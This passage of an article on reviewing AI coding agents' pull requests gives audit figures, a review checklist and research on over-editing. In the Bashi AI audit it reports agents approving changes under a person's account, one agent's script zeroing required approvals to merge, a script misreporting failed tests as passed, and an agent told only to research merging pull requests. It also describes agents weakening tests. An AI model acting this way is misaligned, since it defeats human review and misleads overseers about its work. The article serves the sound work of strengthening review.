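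This system rejected 76% of the defective attempts and 66% of the correct ones. At those rates, if the shop's agent wrote 100 changes and 60 were correct, the system would reject about 30 of the 40 defective changes and about 40 of the 60 correct ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. A current model in the last stage would probably do better, since the small model used there made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

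Passing one of the new tests was no evidence that an attempt was correct. Only 30% of the attempts that passed were correct, about the same as the share among all attempts that changed any code. Failing was slightly more informative, since 82% of the attempts that failed were defective, compared with about 70% of all those that changed any code. These percentages come from only about twenty attempts, so the exact values mean little, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence on the limits of fail-before checks.

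Larger models were not reliably better reviewers. With the organised but unchecked material, Qwen3, which has 235 billion parameters, caught 28% of the defects, while Llama, with 8 billion, caught 70%. Llama also rejected far more correct work, so its higher catch rate doesn't make it the better reviewer. None of these models is close to today's best, and a stronger model might well spot the quirk with the number 1 just by reading. But even a strong reviewer would need something beyond the patch, such as access to the sandbox, to learn how the payment company reports a declined card.

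### Approvals that an agent filed under a person's name

Companies that require human approval may not always get it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) audits the records of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' finances for credit funds. While preparing for an outside audit of its security controls, the company configured GitHub to admit a change to the main branch only after the required tests had passed and an account other than the author's had approved it.

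Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel under Manji's own GitHub account. Some wrote code, while another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals. From 3 to 16 October 2026, 263 changes entered the main branch, excluding automatic updates of outside libraries. GitHub's records show that all of them met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted from Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried signs that an agent had helped write it.

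Some of these approvals relayed a decision Manji had made, and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, so it is unknown how many of the 71 cases lacked a human decision. The cases do show that a GitHub approval identifies an account but not who made the judgement. Most approvals from Manji's account came through a script that first confirmed every check had passed. If no person had read the change, the approval added only an agent's opinion to the test results.

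The other 192 changes had approvals from the company's two engineers. One of them also used agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. As Manji points out, a person who checks only what an agent found may overlook problems the agent missed.

The shared account also let agents get around the rule. Before October, while the team was still introducing the rule, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. On another day, while enforcement was switched off during urgent security work, a merge script recorded that four changes had passed their tests, but three had failed and no test run for the fourth had started before the merge. In August, an agent instructed only to research and report merged two pull requests.

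An approval can also lose its conditions when GitHub records it. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

Manji asked both engineers when their reviews made a difference. One described a test that passed in the automatic run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. The agent's change had been "green by luck", and the team corrected it before merging. The other engineer said that review mattered when the reviewer tried something outside the change, such as values at the limits. Both found little value in reading the change on its own or confirming what the automatic checks already showed.

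The answers two engineers at one startup gave their manager can't establish how much it helps to read the code. METR's maintainers had no tests to run and still found bugs and poor design in many patches that had passed the tests. But they knew their projects well, and most of the patches were probably short, since human fixes for the same kind of task averaged about 17 changed lines.

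## What to check before merging an agent's change

The two engineers at Bashi AI found their reviews most useful when they tried something the automatic checks had not covered. Many of the steps below do that by running or comparing something before anyone reads the code closely. Jarmak recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, so scripts should handle what they can, leaving people to work out what the request meant.

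The times are rough estimates for a change of about a hundred lines, in a project whose tests run in a few minutes.

| Step | Fault it catches | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm from the log that the relevant tests ran | Skipped tests, a crashed runner, a test of the wrong version | 1 minute |
| 2. Read changes to existing tests and test settings | A deleted or weakened check | 2–5 minutes |
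| 3. Run the new tests on the old code | Tests that pass without the change | 5 minutes, or none if a script does it |
| 4. Compare the expected answers with the request | A misreading shared by the code and its tests | 5 minutes |
| 5. List the test doubles and the evidence for their replies | Guesses about outside services | 5 minutes |
| 6. Ask for one recorded exchange with the real service or its sandbox | Replies that differ from the real ones | 5 minutes to read, perhaps an hour to make |
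| 7. Read the error paths | Hidden errors, repeated charges | 10 minutes |
| 8. Plant a fault or two | Assertions that check too little | 10 minutes |
| 9. Check that the change stays within the request | Behaviour that nobody asked for | 10–15 minutes |
| 10. Check credentials, permissions and data migrations | Exposed data, excessive access, damaged records | 15–30 minutes |
| 11. Release gradually, with a way back | Faults that appear only in use | Little reading, but days of waiting |

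The recorded exchange comes early in the list, despite the time it takes, because the agent or a colleague can make it while the reviewer reads the code. The full list takes over an hour, which is too long for most changes.

### The tests

A green mark doesn't show which tests ran, but the log usually does. With pytest's detailed output, the reviewer can look for a line like this:

```text
tests/test_checkout.py::test_declined_card_leaves_order_unpaid PASSED
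```

It also helps to compare the number of tests that ran with the number from the last run on the main branch. If 412 tests ran there and the pull request adds two, the new total should be 414. If it is 409, five tests are missing. The code version in the log must also match the version awaiting the merge.

The next thing to check is any change to existing tests or the settings that control them. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* treats any weakening of the automatic checks as a reason to stop until someone justifies it. Its warning signs include removed or skipped tests, a lower coverage requirement, and a test command ending in `|| true`, which reports success even when tests fail. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice, adds a subtler sign, an assertion that used to compare a value with the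 right answer but now checks only that a value exists.

Reviewers do best to read edits to the tests' expected answers before the code, because the code can make a wrong answer look natural. Many of these edits will be legitimate. For each one, the reviewer looks for the part of the request that makes the old answer wrong.

The fail-before check takes three commands:

```bash
git worktree add --detach ../old main
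cp tests/test_checkout.py ../old/tests/
cd ../old && pytest tests/test_checkout.py
```

The first command makes a second copy of the project as it was before the change, the second adds the new tests to that copy, and the third runs them. For a bug fix, at least one new test should fail because of the bug. GitHub says that if the agent can't write such a test, either its fix is incomplete or it has misunderstood the problem. Requiring a failing test is too strict for a change that shouldn't affect behaviour, such as tidying a working function. For a new feature, a stub has to replace the old code.

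The reviewer checks an expected answer by working it out from the request without looking at the code. In the refund example, counting 30 days from delivery would have exposed the agent's wrong answer. The calculation takes a minute, and the person who made the request is well placed to do it. This check won't help if the request is wrong.

### The outside service

For each test double, the reviewer records what it returns and the evidence that the real service would return the same thing. A dated recording of the real service's response or a contract test that the provider runs is good evidence. A line in the provider's documentation is weaker but acceptable for low-risk calls. An agent's assurance that the test double is realistic is not evidence unless the agent cites one of these sources.

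Some test doubles need no such evidence because the real object is available. If a test used to run against a real database and the agent replaced it with a mock, the reviewer can ask for the test to use the real database again. OWASP says a person should always review new mocks of this kind.

One recorded exchange can't cover a whole service, so it should capture the case where a wrong assumption would do the most harm, such as a declined card for a payment, the second page for a list of orders, or an expired token for a long job. The recording should include the full request and reply, the date, and the API version, with keys and personal details removed. If there is no sandbox, a harmless call to the live service may do.

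### Error paths and planted faults

For every call that can fail, the reviewer asks what the customer will see and what the database will contain afterwards. This is a pattern to look for:

```python
try:
    payments.charge(order.card, order.total)
except PaymentError:
    pass
order.paid = True
```

The code ignores the error and marks the order as paid. Default values that stand in for missing data can also hide a failure, and reviewers need to check whether retries could repeat a charge. They may not have time to follow every path in a large change. GitHub suggests picking the most important one and tracing it from input to output, checking zero, maximum and empty values and the permissions on each branch.

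A reviewer can do a small version of mutation testing by planting a fault by hand. The reviewer picks the line whose failure would do the most harm, breaks it, runs the tests and restores it. If the tests pass with the line broken, the agent has to write one that fails when it is. Two or three planted faults are too few for a meaningful mutation score, but they quickly expose a suite that checks almost nothing.

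The same trick works on a mock. Changing one of its replies to something the service might send shows which parts of the reply the code depends on.

### Edits that nobody requested

OWASP says the most common failure in reviewing coding agents' work is overlooking edits that go beyond the request, though it gives no figures. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how much unneeded code agents leave behind. They examined 7,660 patches that had passed their benchmarks' tests, 6,728 of them from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. For each patch, they removed one block of neighbouring changed lines at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

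On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' own patches, so agents don't seem unusually wasteful. It is more worrying that 89% of the unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error or suppressing one, when the researchers ran extra inputs through the code with and without each block.

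A block can also look unneeded because the benchmark's tests are too weak to fail when it is removed. Goel and colleagues tried a second standard, which also counted a block as needed if it produced behaviour found in the developer's fix. By that standard, agents left 4.5 percentage points more unneeded code than developers, although the standard naturally favours developers. If the tests pass without a block, it is either unrequested or untested, and the agent should tell the reviewer which.

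The unneeded code was also poorly tested, and the tests that agents added caught only 31% of the faults planted in it, compared with 73% in needed code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger features, about a fifth of the code blocks were unneeded, whether agents or developers wrote them. The models that solved more tasks left more unneeded blocks.

An agent can make the first pass at removing unneeded code, but a person still needs to read the change. When researchers asked models to justify every block and drop what they couldn't justify, the models found 36% of the unneeded code, and about two thirds of what they dropped was unneeded. An automatic method removed every block that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests could pass without. It found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the patches stopped working.

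Suppose the shop's checkout pull request also rewrites `delivery_fee`. The reviewer looks for the sentence in the request given to the agent that required this change. If there isn't one, the edit should go into a separate pull request or be removed.

### Credentials, permissions and stored data

New keys are the easiest to check. No key should appear in the code, and a sandbox key should not be able to charge real cards. To check permissions, the reviewer logs in as one customer and tries to open another customer's order.

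New packages also need review. OWASP warns that models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and that attackers register those names and wait for someone to install the packages. It also advises extra care with build scripts and deployment files, which run automatically and often with wide access. A repository can require particular people to approve any change to these files.

A data migration is a script that changes records already in the database. Tests usually start with a few fresh records, so passing them is weak evidence that the script will handle old ones correctly. Suppose the agent replaces the shop's paid-or-unpaid field with a new status field, and the script sets every order without a recorded value to "unpaid". The tests pass, but after the release the shop sends payment reminders to thousands of people who paid years ago. Running the migration on a copy of the real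 data and counting the orders with each status would reveal the error. The old field should also stay in place for a while, because restoring the old code won't bring back deleted data.

### Gradual release

A feature flag is a setting that turns new code on for some customers and not others. Suppose the shop takes 3,000 orders a day, the bank declines one card in fifty, and the new checkout starts with 1% of orders. There is a 45% chance that at least one of those 30 orders has a declined card on the first day, and a 99% chance within a week. If the new checkout ships orders when the card is declined, the shop loses payment for about 4 orders that week, compared with about 420 in a full release.

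A feature flag limits losses only if somebody compares the orders the shop marked as paid with the payment company's own list, because an unpaid order causes no error message. Turning the flag off stops further losses but doesn't bring back goods that have already shipped.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by agents for 30 days and confirmed that a later change fixed a fault in 4.5% of them. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came in the first week, so that week deserves the closest attention, but a feature flag removed after seven days would not be there to help with the other half. These figures exclude faults that nobody noticed or fixed.

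### The payment pull request

In the payment pull request, the mock returns status 402 for a declined card, but the real service returns 200, so the shop ships unpaid orders.

The first four steps don't reveal this problem. Both tests ran, and the agent didn't change any existing tests. Because the function is new, the reviewer replaces it with stubs. The test for an approved card fails with a stub that does nothing, and the test for a declined card fails with one that marks every order as paid, so both tests can detect that the function's logic is missing. Their expected results also match the request.

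Step 5 raises the first doubt. The reviewer lists the mock's two replies, asks where the 402 came from, and finds no source. Step 6 settles the matter in one exchange:

```text
Mock:     status 402, "authorised": false
Sandbox:  status 200, "authorised": false
```

The reviewer has to ask for a recorded API response for a declined card, because a recorded approval would have matched the mock exactly and made the mock look more trustworthy than it was.

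Reading the code at step 7 might also reveal the fault. Both of the mock's replies include an `authorised` field that the function never reads. An attentive reader could wonder why it is there, but one looking for missing timeouts could easily overlook it.

Planted faults are misleading here because the tests catch them, which makes the suite look strong. Removing the condition on the status makes the test for a declined card fail, and changing 200 to 201 makes the test for an approved card fail. Changing the mock's reply for a declined card to status 200 does expose the problem, because checkout then marks the order as paid. But a reviewer who thinks of trying that already partly suspects the problem.

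Steps 9 and 10 miss the fault because the change is within the request and touches no permissions or old records. A gradual release would catch it after a few unpaid parcels, if someone checks the payments. Once the recorded reply replaces the guess in the mock, the test for a declined card fails, and the agent can use that reply as a reliable reference to correct the function.

### Changes that cause trouble together

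Reviewing pull requests one at a time can miss damage that they do in combination. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, 37signals co-founder and chief technology officer David Heinemeier Hansson recalls that the company let its designers produce features by prompting agents around February 2026, while it was building Basecamp 5, its project-management tool. He says many of the resulting pull requests could perhaps be justified individually, but "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers had to clean up by hand.

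In 37signals' *Pencils down*, recorded before the launch, he describes the policy of merging everything and fixing it afterwards as "creaking". Senior programmers couldn't keep up with the amount of code coming in. In 37signals' *AI challenges in software development*, from July, he explains the rule that replaced it. Anyone may get a feature working on a separate branch and show it to colleagues, but someone senior must review changes from designers or junior programmers before they merge them into the main code. The reviewer may keep the idea and the design but throw away all the code. He says this is easier to accept than it used to be because nobody has spent weeks writing it.

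Heinemeier Hansson gives no measurements and says agents have improved since February. But the mechanism doesn't depend much on the model. In the shop, three overnight changes might each need to check whether an order is paid. Checkout sets a field called `paid`, the refund code looks for a charge number, and the receipts page checks that the balance is zero. Each change passes its own tests. Then a customer pays with a gift card, which leaves no charge number, and the refund code treats the order as unpaid.

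To catch agents doing the same thing in several different ways, a team can set aside an hour a week to read everything they have merged in one area as a single change. If changes depend on each other, the team has to review them together before merging any of them. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes how a team at Google's Office of the CTO split one enormous pull request into pieces. Reviewers approved some pieces while related ones waited, and by the end of the week the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. Small pull requests are easier to read, but somebody still has to run the tests on all the pieces together.

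### Where to spend limited attention

A reviewer who splits two hours equally among 20 agent changes has six minutes for each, which isn't enough to finish the first four steps properly. If 16 of the changes are harmless, spending one minute on each of those leaves 26 minutes for each of the other four.

At the harmless end is a pure function, one whose result depends only on its inputs and which changes nothing else, when a trusted version already exists to compare it with. If an agent rewrites `delivery_fee`, the reviewer can try every order total below 10,000.00:

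```python
for total in range(1_000_000):
    assert new_delivery_fee(total) == delivery_fee(total)
```

This takes about a second. If it passes, the new function is right everywhere in that range that the old one was. There are no mocks to check and no data at risk, so the reviewer only has to glance at the file list and see whether the new version is readable.

Code that moves money or deletes data needs the most checking. It usually has no trusted version to compare it with, it involves outside services, and one bad run can be impossible to undo. A job that deletes inactive customer accounts, for example, needs every step on the list. It should also begin with a trial run that only prints the accounts it would delete, so a person can look for any that should be kept.

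GitHub's *The cost of saying yes has changed* makes a similar distinction. Displaying an existing field or reorganising a well-tested helper function is usually a small request, but changing authorisation or how long the company keeps data is not, however tidy the code. The article suggests asking the agent for the smallest possible patch and a list of every file it touched. If the agent edited the login system in order to display one date, the request was larger than it seemed.

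Heinemeier Hansson divides his attention in much the same way. Agents wrote all the code for a recent version of Omarchy, his Linux-based operating system. He reviewed its overall shape and read the critical parts line by line, but never looked at much of the user interface.

The reviewer should categorize a change by the files it modifies and what they do, because the agent's description can be wrong. For example, a change described as "display" belongs in the dangerous category if it shows a customer's address to the wrong person.

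### Published guidance and its evidence

GitHub's documentation page starts with running the tests and scanning tools, and covers deleted or skipped tests in its fifth step. GitHub's ten-minute routine in *Agent pull requests are everywhere* starts with weakened checks, before any application code. The second order is better because a pass means little until the reviewer knows that the agent hasn't altered the checks. Neither list includes checking what a mock's replies are based on, so a reviewer could follow both and still merge the payment pull request.

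Google's guide for reviewers, in a copy published by Advinans, warns that "Tests do not test themselves" and tells the reviewer to ask whether the tests would fail if the code were broken. Steps 3 and 8 check this by experiment. Google's book on software engineering describes three separate approvals: one for correctness, one from an owner of that part of the code, and one for readability. One person can often give all three. Google considers making sure colleagues can understand a change a more important purpose of review than catching bugs, and treats review as one of several defences.

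Microsoft (2025) asks its .NET programmers for tests that compare specific values and warns against needless edits to existing tests. On GitHub, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply one of that change's required approvals (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*).

OWASP makes the strongest claim, that tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance. That is right for errors that come from misreading the task. But the agent's tests are still worth having as protection against coding slips. In the study by Goel and colleagues, tests that agents added caught 68% of all the planted faults, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files.

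Most of this advice is based on experience rather than experiments. There is often good evidence that a problem exists, but much less evidence that a reviewer's check will find it.

| Step | Evidence that the problem occurs | Evidence that the check helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test log | Documented cases, no reliable rates | Judgement |
| 2. Changes to existing tests | Measured, and blatant tampering seems uncommon | Judgement |
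| 3. New tests on old code | Measured | Measured: it exposes uninformative tests, but telling agents did not clearly produce more fixes |
| 4. Expected answers | Measured | Judgement |
| 5–6. Test doubles and a recorded exchange | Measured for storage services, cases elsewhere | Measured for full test runs against real storage, otherwise judgement |
| 7. Error paths | Documented cases | Judgement |
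| 8. Planted faults | Measured | Measured for automatic tools, not for two or three faults by hand |
| 9. Scope | Measured | Measured for models checking their own work, not for people |
| 10. Credentials, permissions and migrations | Documented cases | Judgement |
| 11. Gradual release | Measured for the timing of later fixes | Arithmetic and judgement |

The guides also disagree about when a person can stop reviewing a change. Boonstra's team approves some changes on condition that the tests pass, to avoid a 12-hour wait between time zones. That is reasonable if the reviewer has already read the tests and knows where the mocks' replies came from. Otherwise, the tests alone decide whether the change is merged. Boonstra also reports that people who are constantly asked for small approvals start clicking "Approve" by reflex. The team now attaches an AI-written summary of the risks to every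 pull request, which can direct a tired reviewer to the right file. But if the model that writes the summary also treats 402 as the response to a declined card, the summary won't list the payment service's reply as a risk.
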